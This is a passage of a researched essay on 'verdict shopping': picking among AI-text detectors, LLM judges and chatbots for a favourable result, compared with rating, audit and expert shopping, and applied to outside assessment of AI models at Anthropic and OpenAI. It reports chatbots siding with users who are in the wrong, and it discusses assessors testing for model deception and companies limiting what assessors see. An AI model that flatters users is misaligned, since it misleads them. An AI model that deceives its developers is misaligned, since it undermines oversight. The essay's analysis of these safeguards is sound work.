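The editor should ask how many detectors the subscriber tried, who chose them, and how many times the subscriber ran each one. It also helps to ask whether the subscriber would have tried another if the first had cleared the essay.

The number of essays checked matters too. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of human writing has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 200 human-written essays. A single flag is therefore much weaker evidence if a subscriber ran the magazine's whole archive through the detector than if they checked only one essay.

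The editor usually can't verify the answers, but people find it easier to leave out an inconvenient result than to lie about it when asked directly. The risk of shopping is also lower if a neutral party chose the evaluator beforehand. A professor whose university bought one detector for all its courses has less choice than one who goes looking for a detector after reading a suspicious essay.

### The outputs and the configuration

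Next, the editor should request the exact text that the subscriber submitted, the detector's complete output, its version and settings, and the date. These can expose a misleading quotation. For example, some detectors can return "Mixed", which an accuser might report as "AI" and an author as "not AI". The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on AI text that imitated particular authors. Pangram, one of the three, missed 10.1% of it if "Mixed" counted as a miss, and 6.1% if it counted as a detection.

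Rerunning the same configuration reveals little about whether someone shopped for a verdict. The rerun will usually return the same verdict even if they did, and a different one may only mean that the company has updated the detector.

### Evaluators that the recipient chooses

The editor can then run the essay through a detector that the subscriber did not choose. The editor should pick the detector before seeing any results and keep its verdict whatever it is, because otherwise the editor is also shopping for a verdict. This single verdict can be stronger evidence than the one the subscriber cited, just as a pass from one judge named in advance is stronger evidence than a pass picked from five.

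A second detector is most useful if it works differently from the cited one. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero measures how surprising a text's word choices are, while Pangram is a trained classifier that does not. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. Detectors that rely on predictability can therefore mistake published human writing for AI output. This may be why one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane. Another detector of the same kind might have made the same mistake and appeared to confirm the verdict.

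If the fresh detector disagrees with the cited one, the editor knows that the case is doubtful. The disagreement doesn't show that the subscriber shopped for a verdict, because a single honest run of one detector can also give a wrong verdict by chance.

### Known leniency

A verdict means more when it goes against the evaluator's usual bias. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's grading test were wrongful passes, so a fail from that judge is strong evidence, while a pass deserves more caution.

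Average error rates may not apply to a particular writer. The editor could run the cited detector on ten pieces that the author wrote before chatbots existed, preferably unpublished ones that no language model was trained on. If it flags several, its verdict on the disputed essay means little. If it flags none, the editor can rule out only a very high rate of false flags for this author, since a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of the author's work would still clear all ten pieces about 6% of the time.

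### When nothing is disclosed

If the subscriber won't answer, the editor can work out how many hidden attempts would make the verdict too weak to act on. Let $a$ be the chance that one attempt wrongly gives the verdict the subscriber wants. After $m$ independent attempts, a cited verdict multiplies the odds by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-a)^m}$$

If the editor needs evidence that multiplies the odds by at least $K$, the verdict is too weak once

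$$m > \frac{\ln(1 - 1/K)}{\ln(1-a)}$$

For example, an editor who starts at even odds and wants to be 75% sure needs the odds to triple, so $K = 3$:

| Chance of a wrong verdict per attempt | Attempts that make the verdict too weak |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
| 5% | 8 |
| 1% | 41 |
| 0.1% | 406 |

The editor can compare these numbers with what the subscriber could easily have done. Pasting an essay into eight detectors takes a few minutes, but few people would find 41 detectors. With an LLM judge, each rewording of the prompt counts as another attempt, so someone could make 41 attempts in an afternoon. The table assumes that every attempt has the same error rate. Correlated errors raise the number of attempts needed above the table's figures.

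### Detectors of AI-written text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one based on RoBERTa, an older language model. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and matching passages from each of four language models. They propose that an institution begin with a policy cap, which is the largest share of human-written texts it is willing to flag by mistake. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss:

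| Detector | AI text missed, cap of 0.5% | AI text missed, cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet a 0.5% cap on such errors only by flagging nothing. Someone who wanted to discredit GPTZero could therefore choose the 0.5% cap, while someone who wanted to defend it could choose a cap above 0.71%. An institution should set its cap before it compares detectors.

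Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the misses, which probably makes the detectors look slightly better than they are. They expect the results to change as detectors and language models develop.

The cap applies to each detector separately, so a school that held all four to 0.5% and acted on a flag from any of them could wrongly accuse up to 2% of honest students.

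Epoch AI's newer test used 495 passages by humans, plus passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Zero in 495 is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. All three detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a short prompt. But when the models first read five passages by an author and imitated that author's style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the three missed between 24% and 29%. A "human" verdict on a scientific paper is therefore weaker evidence than the same verdict on a short story.

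There are many more detectors to choose from than these three. When the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, tested five detectors in 2026, some recognised every human text and others got every one wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. In August 2026, a writer for Search Engine Journal tested their own article from July 2021. One tool rated it 86% human and another 76% AI-generated.

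With so many detectors to choose from, both accuser and accused can shop for the verdict they want. Suppose there are five detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of human essays and misses 10% of AI-written ones, and their errors are independent. An accuser who tries all five can get at least one flag against 23% of honest students. A student who used AI and tries all five can get at least one clearance 41% of the time.

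Newsday reports that a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave Orion Newby's history essay a zero, and that the detector Turnitin rated it 100% AI-generated. Two other detectors that Newby tried classified it as human-written. The university upheld the accusation, and Newby sued. In January 2026, a judge found the decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The judge wrote that the officer in charge had "failed to even consider" the two other results, and objected that the same officer had decided the appeal.

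An officer can consider such results and still question them. At the error rates above, two detectors would both clear an AI-written essay 1% of the time. If the student ran five detectors and cited the two most favourable, the figure would be 8%. The officer can find out which figure applies by asking how many detectors the student ran, and can ask the accuser the same question.

The same question applies when a complaint mentions several tools, because three flags from three detectors would be much stronger evidence than three from ten. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client had rejected a writing sample because "multiple" detectors flagged it, although McGraw had written it without AI. The client told NPR that the results were not the deciding factor.

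Even when nobody has shopped for a verdict, an accurate detector can be wrong about a particular text. *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), a newsletter post, discusses this problem in response to an accusation that AI had written the story that won that year's Caine Prize for African writing. A detector might catch all AI text and wrongly flag only 0.5% of human text. If 1% of 10,000 stories are AI-written, that detector will flag 100 AI-written stories and about 50 human ones, so about a third of its flags will be wrong.

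The law firm Steptoe advises universities not to treat a detector as conclusive, and to let students challenge its reliability. Editors can more easily avoid a dispute, because they can decline a submission without giving a reason. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects a writer's reputation, but a writer whom a detector wrongly flagged may never learn of it and so have no chance to object.

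### Chatbots as evidence of what words mean

American courts often interpret the words of a law or contract as ordinary speakers would understand them. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether installing a trampoline in a garden counted as "landscaping". Dictionaries gave no clear answer, so Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

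Newsom was more systematic in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), which concerned whether a robber who threatened someone with a gun had "physically restrained" them. After noticing that ChatGPT answered slightly differently when asked again, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" According to AEI, a think tank, Newsom found that the answers shared a common core, and included them in an appendix to a concurrence, a separate opinion that agrees with the court's result. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) notes that Newsom regards chatbots as a complement to other tools of interpretation, not a replacement for them.

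This is much better disclosure than most automated verdicts get. A reader can see the question and the models, and check whether the answers agree. But the 30 answers came from three models, so they are closer to three opinions than to 30. Repeating one question also measures only random variation between runs, not whether a different wording would have changed the answer.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 imaginary insurance disputes, phrasing the question nine ways. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same answer under all nine phrasings. In the rest, a litigant could have obtained either answer by choosing the phrasing, a practice that Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

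Some phrasings, such as asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, were hard even for people. Even without the four phrasings that most often changed the answer, the remaining five agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4 was steadier than most models, giving the same answer under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. That would reassure a judge who picks one ordinary phrasing, but a litigant who wants a particular answer needs only one phrasing that produces it.

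These models are old, many are small, and the test recorded only the start of each answer, so they could not reason before answering. Current models may be much less sensitive to wording. A model whose answers never changed with the wording could still be wrong about how people use a word, so Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of an average of 30 people per dispute. GPT-4 did best, predicting the majority view in 83% of disputes with a cut-off chosen using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%.

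A judge who receives a chatbot's answer from one side can ask for every prompt that side tried, then put the question in neutral and reversed forms to models that neither side chose. If the answer changes, it should carry little weight. If it stays the same, the judge still knows only what the models return. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a chatbot for a word's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer. A model gave an unqualified "yes" to some prompts asking whether a trampoline counts as landscaping, and the opposite answer to others. A survey could show that people are divided. Chief Justice John Roberts said during a Supreme Court hearing that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English.

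### Chatbots that side with the user

People also ask chatbots to judge their personal conflicts. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault. They chose posts where most human readers thought the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

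The study, published in *Science* in 2026, also included experiments with more than 2,400 people. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. They also preferred the flattering models to more critical ones, which gives people a reason to return to an evaluator that favours them.

Suppose a chatbot sides with 95% of users who are in the right and 51% of those who are in the wrong. Its support raises the odds that the user is right only 1.9-fold. Support from three such chatbots would raise them about 6.5-fold if their errors were independent. But if all three flatter users for the same reasons, the second and third add almost no evidence. Criticism from a flattering chatbot is more informative. In this example, it lowers the odds almost tenfold.

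A user can test for flattery by describing the conflict from the other person's side, without revealing which person they are. If the chatbot sides with whoever tells the story, its support isn't evidence that the user is right. If it gives the same judgement both times, it probably isn't just flattering the user, but its judgement still rests only on the facts the user included. Wording can also affect the result. Scientific American mentions another study in which changes to pronouns, tone and other cues reversed models' advice on posts from the same forum.

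### When a second evaluator corrects the first

It is still fine to ask a second evaluator, which often corrects the first one's mistake. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero both cleared all 19 human passages that Originality.ai had flagged. A rule against second opinions would have left those 19 authors without a defence.

The institution has to name the second evaluator in advance. That evaluator must have known error rates and preferably work differently from the first. The institution also has to decide beforehand who gets a second opinion and what happens if the two evaluators disagree, and it has to record both results. A school might check every essay with Originality.ai, send each flagged essay to Pangram, and investigate only if both flag it. Under that rule, neither the student nor the teacher can turn to a third detector.

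This rule can only clear students, so it reduces false accusations but misses more AI text. On Epoch AI's passages, it would have flagged none of the human writing but missed between 18% and 28% of the AI text that imitated an author, depending on how many passages both detectors missed. Pangram alone also flagged no human writing and missed only 10% of that AI text, so the school might do better without Originality.ai, as long as it decides this before it has a particular student's essay to check.

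## What other fields learned from ratings, audits and expert opinions

A school makes its own rules, so it can decide in advance who gets a second opinion on an essay. Investors, patients and judges also rely on verdicts that an interested party obtained, and regulators and courts were trying to limit shopping for those verdicts long before language models existed. Their rules apply to human evaluators, and researchers have measured how some of those rules worked.

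### Credit ratings

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency such as Moody's or S&P to rate how safe the bonds are. For complex securities, the issuer can often get a private rating first and pay to publish it only if it likes the result.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled an issuer who can obtain two private ratings and publish both, one or neither. Every agency in the model is honest. Its rating equals the asset's true value plus a random error, and a "complex" asset is one with larger errors. Investors pay

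$$p = \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}[u \mid I] - \rho x \,\text{Var}[u \mid I]\right)$$

Here $u$ is the asset's payoff, $I$ is the published information, $r$ is the return on a safe asset, $\rho$ is investors' dislike of risk and $x$ is the amount for sale. A second rating always reduces uncertainty, which raises the price. But a low second rating also reduces the expected payoff.

Suppose that investors initially expect a payoff of 10 with a variance of 0.5, that rating errors also have a variance of 0.5, and that $r = 1$, $\rho = 1$ and $x = 2.5$. The issuer's first rating is 10.5. Publishing it alone gives a price of 9.63. If the second rating is 10.3, publishing both raises the price to 9.85. If the second rating is 9, publishing both lowers the price to 9.42, so the issuer hides the second rating.

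Two ratings of a simple asset are usually close, so the issuer gains little by hiding one. Ratings of a complex asset differ more, and the published ones are too high on average even though every agency is unbiased. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, this bias grew with complexity until ratings became too unreliable to be worth buying. An issuer may even make an asset more complex to get a wider choice of ratings. Adding agencies also makes the bias worse, just as adding judges raises the expected highest score.

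Skreta and Veldkamp offer this as a possible reason why ratings failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Sales of CDOs, which are complex bundles of debt, rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Complex CDOs then defaulted more often than simple corporate bonds with identical ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp acknowledge that errors shared by all the agencies could also explain this. Their model depends on investors taking published ratings at face value, an assumption they defend by arguing that investors had learned to trust ratings when most assets were simple.

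Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, instead assume that investors adjust their prices because they know issuers shop for ratings. The outcome depends on whether investors know which agencies the issuer contacted. If they do, the issuer has to publish every rating, because investors will assume a missing one is bad.

Suppose that half of all bonds are good and that each agency independently gives the right rating, high or low, 80% of the time. An investor sees one high rating:

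| What the investor knows | Chance that the bond is good |
|---|---|
| The issuer asked one agency | 80% |
| The issuer asked two agencies | 50% |
| Half of issuers ask one agency and half ask two | 68% |

If investors know that an issuer asked two agencies but see only one high rating, they can infer that the other was low, because the issuer would have published a second high one. Hiding the number of agencies asked therefore makes a bond with a hidden low rating look 18 percentage points more likely to be good. It also makes the bond of an honest issuer who asked only one agency look 12 points less likely to be good.

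Investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model are right on average, but they still fund some bad projects because selective disclosure makes ratings less informative. Issuers lose too, since they cannot credibly promise not to shop and end up buying more ratings than they need. Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that regulators should make issuers disclose that they received a private rating. Disclosing only that the issuer contacted a rating agency can be enough, because investors will draw their own conclusions if the issuer publishes no rating.

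### What happened in the bond market

Kronlund's *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* tested whether firms favour the agencies that have rated their existing bonds more generously than other agencies have. According to the study's *Internet Appendix*, the most generous agency was about 5 percentage points more likely than the harshest to rate the firm's next bond. The gap was 11.5 to 18 points among bonds with only one rating, depending on the statistical controls, but there was no clear gap among bonds with two.

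Agencies' leanings were also stable. An agency that favoured a firm had favoured it the year before in 76% to 81% of cases, depending on the agency. An issuer could therefore often predict, without requesting any private ratings, which agency would favour it. A rule that required issuers to disclose every rating request would miss this kind of shopping.

Kronlund also found that issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. The effect on the ratings was small. On a 21-step scale, S&P's ratings were 0.06 to 0.31 of a step lower when they came after the sale.

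Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, but investors demanded higher yields to hold them. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, similarly found that investors charged firms more to borrow when the ratings paid for by firms were higher than the ratings paid for by investors. Buyers of ordinary corporate bonds therefore allow for at least some of the bias, but this doesn't show that buyers of complex CDOs did the same.

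*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) concluded that firms seek additional ratings mainly because regulations treat bonds differently according to their ratings, and it did not find shopping in this market. Kronlund's strongest evidence concerns bonds with a single rating, so the two findings may partly describe different bonds.

The SEC proposed in 1994 to make issuers disclose the ratings they had obtained, but never acted on the proposal, according to its *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009). In 2009, it proposed that issuers disclose certain preliminary ratings and any final ratings they had not used, so that investors would know when an issuer might have shopped for a rating. The draft text, published with the SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009), required disclosure even if the issuer had since altered the security. This would have closed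 a loophole that Skreta and Veldkamp identified, in which an issuer makes a tiny change to an asset so that an unwelcome rating no longer applies.

The SEC did not adopt that proposal. According to Sangiorgi and Spatt, the rules it adopted in 2014 cover preliminary ratings that an agency expects to publish, but not the private ratings an issuer collects before choosing an agency.

### Changing auditors

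US companies that changed auditors faced stricter disclosure rules than UK companies, according to Lennox (2002) in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*. A listed US company had to promptly report the change to the SEC, along with any disagreements with the old auditor and any qualified opinions from the previous two years. The old auditor had to notify the SEC separately, so the SEC could identify companies that failed to report. The UK had no comparable requirement to notify the London Stock Exchange.

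Lennox argues that new auditors' opinions should be compared with those the old auditors would have given in the same year. Earlier US studies had compared them with the old auditors' last opinions, found that they were generally no more favourable, and concluded that switching was futile. Suppose that 100 struggling companies change auditors. Last year, the old auditors gave 40 of them bad opinions. This year, the companies' finances are worse and the old auditors would have given 60, but the new ones give only 40. Switching has saved 20 companies from a bad opinion, even though the number of bad opinions is the same as last year.

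Lennox therefore used data on companies that switched auditors and companies that didn't to predict what opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite choice. In both the UK and the US, companies tended to switch when it improved their chances of a favourable opinion. Lennox estimates that shopping motivated 17% of US auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998, so the disclosure rules had not eliminated it. The rules may still have discouraged some companies, since an earlier study found that share prices fell when a company disclosed a disagreement with its auditor.

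Audit committees, which oversee auditing on behalf of a company's board, were more likely to disapprove when companies dismissed auditors to shop for a favourable opinion. But independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. Lennox cannot tell whether these members resigned in protest or managers pushed them out.

Companies can also shop for opinions without changing audit firms. *Do audit clients successfully engage in opinion shopping?* found that Chinese companies obtained better opinions by switching to another partner in the same firm. The companies that succeeded had lower-quality earnings figures, which suggests that the new partners were too lenient.

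The US study *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that companies avoided warnings about their survival by moving to another office of the same audit firm. But these companies tended to be at low risk of bankruptcy, and they chose offices that rarely issued false warnings. They were probably replacing an inaccurate auditor with a better one, which a rule against all switching would also have prevented.

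### Research ethics boards

Medical trials on people in the US generally need approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board. In 1998, government inspectors reported a few cases in which researchers unhappy with one board had gone to another without telling it about the first. The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) asked for comments on whether researchers should have to disclose earlier reviews.

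The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, saw several difficulties with requiring researchers to disclose earlier reviews. Requiring them to disclose only rejections would treat rejections as more reliable than approvals. If they had to disclose everything, boards might have to start recording their reasons for approving studies. A board might also follow a famous institution's decision, even a poor one. And the FDA would struggle to catch violations, because it often wouldn't know that an earlier review had taken place.

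The FDA received 55 comments. Most reported little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping, and many warned of extra work and delays. The FDA's withdrawal notice of the same title (2006) concluded that shopping either didn't happen or wasn't serious enough to need a rule. The comments were weak evidence for this, since a board that doesn't know about an earlier rejection can't report shopping.

Three years later, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent three boards a plan to test a fictional medical device on people. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reports that one board unanimously approved the plan after minor edits and recorded that the device was "probably very safe". An employee of another board called the plan "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".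 A real company could have used the approval and kept quiet about the other two boards.

The investigators had chosen boards with light paperwork, so the test shows that shopping was feasible but not how common it was. They also invented a board, registered it with the government and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for trials involving invasive surgery. Any rule about choosing among evaluators therefore also needs to control who can become an evaluator.

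The FDA (2022) has since proposed that most US studies at several sites rely on a single board. This would leave fewer verdicts to choose from, but someone would still have to choose the board. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the drug industry's trade group asked that the sponsor, usually the company whose product is being tested, make that choice.

### Expert witnesses

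English courts have more control over expert shopping because a party needs the court's permission to rely on an expert. James (2007), in *Closing down*, contrasts the English system, where parties find their own experts and can discard unhelpful ones, with continental European systems, where courts usually appoint the experts. Urquhart and Payne (2011), in *Closing down sale*, describe the typical problem, in which a claimant obtains a report from one expert before suing, then drops that report and relies on another expert.

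In *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011), the Court of Appeal addressed expert shopping by normally requiring a party who wants a new expert to disclose the old expert's report, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Permission to change experts only if good reason* (2012). In *Guntrip v Cheney Coaches* (2012), the court added that the party needs a good reason to get permission, and that an expert's change of mind is not enough.

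This condition is easiest to apply when the first expert has written a report. In *Rogerson v Eco Top Heat & Power Ltd*, a company that wanted to change experts argued that it had nothing suitable to disclose. Its first expert had not written even a draft, and the only written record of the expert's opinion was a lawyer's confidential note of a meeting. A party that anticipates the rule could therefore try to keep the first expert's advice oral.

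### Four remedies

These fields suggest four ways to limit shopping. Each has a cost and a known way around it:

| Remedy | Main cost | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose every attempt | Extra records; later evaluators may defer to earlier ones | Get advice orally, or alter the product so that the old verdict no longer applies |
| Forbid parallel applications | Slower decisions | Apply to evaluators one after another |
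| Let someone else choose | The chooser may have little money or reason to choose well | Influence or replace the chooser |
| Assign at random | The outcome depends partly on luck | Withdraw and try again, or apply where there are few evaluators |

Disclosure works best when someone other than the interested party can enforce it. A company's former auditor could report a switch to the SEC, and an English judge can refuse permission for a new expert. The FDA would have had neither safeguard, because it would have relied on researchers to report their own rejections.

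A ban on parallel applications achieves little by itself. Academic journals generally forbid authors to submit a paper to two journals at once, but authors can try another journal after each rejection. As with the company that tried five judges one at a time, the chance of getting a false pass is the same as if the author had applied to all of them together. The ban has to cover later applications too, with an exception for good reasons, like the one English courts allow, because without an exception a mistaken first verdict would be final.

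Giving the choice to the people who rely on the verdict removes most of the reason to hide bad results. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, investors who buy their own ratings use all the information they have, because ignoring a low rating would only hurt themselves. But these ratings are hard to fund. If producing a rating costs $c$ per investor and only a share $\lambda$ of investors buy it, each buyer must pay $c/\lambda$, which is ten times $c$ when a tenth of investors buy. Others can learn something from the asset's price without paying, so the market for ratings may collapse. A single regulated agency would also prevent shopping, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that a monopoly has little incentive to produce reliable ratings.

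Having a neutral party choose evaluators also affects the evaluators' businesses. In *Speed Medical v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), a firm that arranged about 9,500 medical reports a month challenged MedCo, an official English system for obtaining reports in injury claims, arguing that it had reduced the firm's business.

Random assignment prevents anyone from picking the most lenient evaluator, but it doesn't make the evaluators stricter. Suppose five evaluators have false pass rates of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. A shopper who knows these rates can choose the last evaluator and get a bad product through 60% of the time. Under random assignment, the chance falls to the average, 20%. If the shopper can withdraw after a fail and draw once more from the same five, the chance rises to 36%, assuming the verdicts are independent.

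Many courts assign judges by lot so that litigants can't choose them. But litigants who can choose where to file can still pick their judge by filing where only one sits. Random assignment also gives each judge a similar mix of cases on average, so large differences in their decisions show who is unusually lenient or strict.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Human evaluators are expensive, which limits how many a shopper can try, whereas trying again with an LLM judge costs almost nothing. Sangiorgi and Spatt found that high enough fees can stop shopping altogether. A 2008 settlement with the New York attorney general applied the same idea by requiring the three main rating agencies to charge for private ratings as well as published ones.

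Human evaluators also know what verdicts they have given. An auditor knows that a client has left and can tell the regulator, and an ethics board keeps minutes that investigators can request. A company that provides a language model may keep logs, but it usually can't tell whether a request was a safety test, a trial run or something unrelated. If the shopper runs a downloaded model, nobody else has a record.

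Rules based on the number of evaluators also work poorly when the evaluators are software. When Skreta and Veldkamp wrote, two agencies had 80% of the ratings market, so an investor could guess which agencies an issuer might have asked. Vaugrante and Hagendorff could build 120 LLM judges for a single task. Even if a rule allowed only one model, a company could still try many prompts, much as it can change partners within one audit firm.

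But low costs also help the reader. Investor-paid ratings are hard to sustain because someone has to pay analysts, whereas a regulator or customer can run its own LLM judge for a few dollars. It can also run the same frozen judge on every company's chatbot, while nobody can have the same auditor examine every company in a market. The main obstacle is access to the chatbot's answers, since a company could supply only the ones it likes.

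## Rules for automated verdicts on AI systems

A rule can limit who evaluates an AI system or which software gives the verdict. Laws and company agreements mostly limit who evaluates. They may forbid a developer to apply to two assessors at once, or let an outside group publish its findings, without specifying which judge, prompt and threshold produce the score, so a developer can comply and still pick the most lenient software.

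### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, some developers of high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Annex VII of the Act prevents parallel applications by requiring the developer to declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to any other notified body. Article 45 makes it harder to try again elsewhere after a failure, because notified bodies must tell each other about approvals and certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

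A developer that expects a refusal could withdraw its application first. Article 45 requires notified bodies that assess the same kinds of system to share information about negative results, but it does not mention withdrawn applications. By contrast, the EU's rules on medical devices require a notified body to tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws before a decision.

Nothing in Annex VII stops a developer from testing its system privately with many judges before it applies. The notified body has some protection against a flattering choice of test, because it can ask for more evidence and must run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it. The Act leaves the notified body to choose the software for those tests.

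This procedure applies mainly to biometric systems, such as face recognition, and even their developers can often assess themselves if they fully apply the EU's technical standards. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring and exam grading, the Act requires developers to assess their own systems. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

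### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law under which employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer chooses the auditor and decides whether its tool falls under the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement.

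In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit summaries from 18, or about 5%. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from ones that are hiding a bad audit, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

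New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17.

Employers that do publish can also shop for a favourable audit. The law requires a summary of the most recent audit, so an employer that dislikes one audit can commission another and publish that. A better rule would require employers to register each audit before it starts, and require those that claim an exemption to file a short statement so that an inspector could check the claim.

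### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outside groups examine their systems from the inside. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Both companies had pledged under a White House accord to work with independent evaluators, but each chose its own evaluators.

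The terms for METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers.

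| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Apollo publishes two reports |
| What the company can remove | Material in predefined categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
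| What the assessor can reveal about the limits | Whether it thinks the removals were justified | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How removals affect its conclusions |

Anthropic decides whether material falls into one of its categories, so METR's right to object in public is an important safeguard. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

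METR's reports are more informative now that Anthropic cannot veto them. A few days after the new terms appeared, METR published a review it had written under the old ones, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, METR discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though Anthropic made no redactions. Readers of such reviews could not tell whether Anthropic had vetoed others. Under the new terms, a critical report should appear as reliably as a favourable one, apart from any redacted material.

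OpenAI's restriction on internal-only models leaves a larger gap. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has released. If Transluce found a serious problem in the internal model and none in the others, its public report could look favourable even though every sentence in it was true. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them.

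The terms for the three assessors in the table don't let the company alter a conclusion, but a company can still influence what an assessor finds by controlling what it sees. Suppose that 5% of a model's conversations show misconduct. An assessor that reads 60 conversations drawn at random has less than a 5% chance of seeing none of it. If the company picks the 60, the assessor may see no misconduct, however strict its judge is. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would act against users.

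Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

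Payment is less of a problem in these pilots than in credit ratings. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only its computing and office costs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic does not pay METR either, and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. But an assessor can also depend on a company for access. If OpenAI does not renew a critical assessor's pilot, the assessor loses access it cannot get elsewhere.

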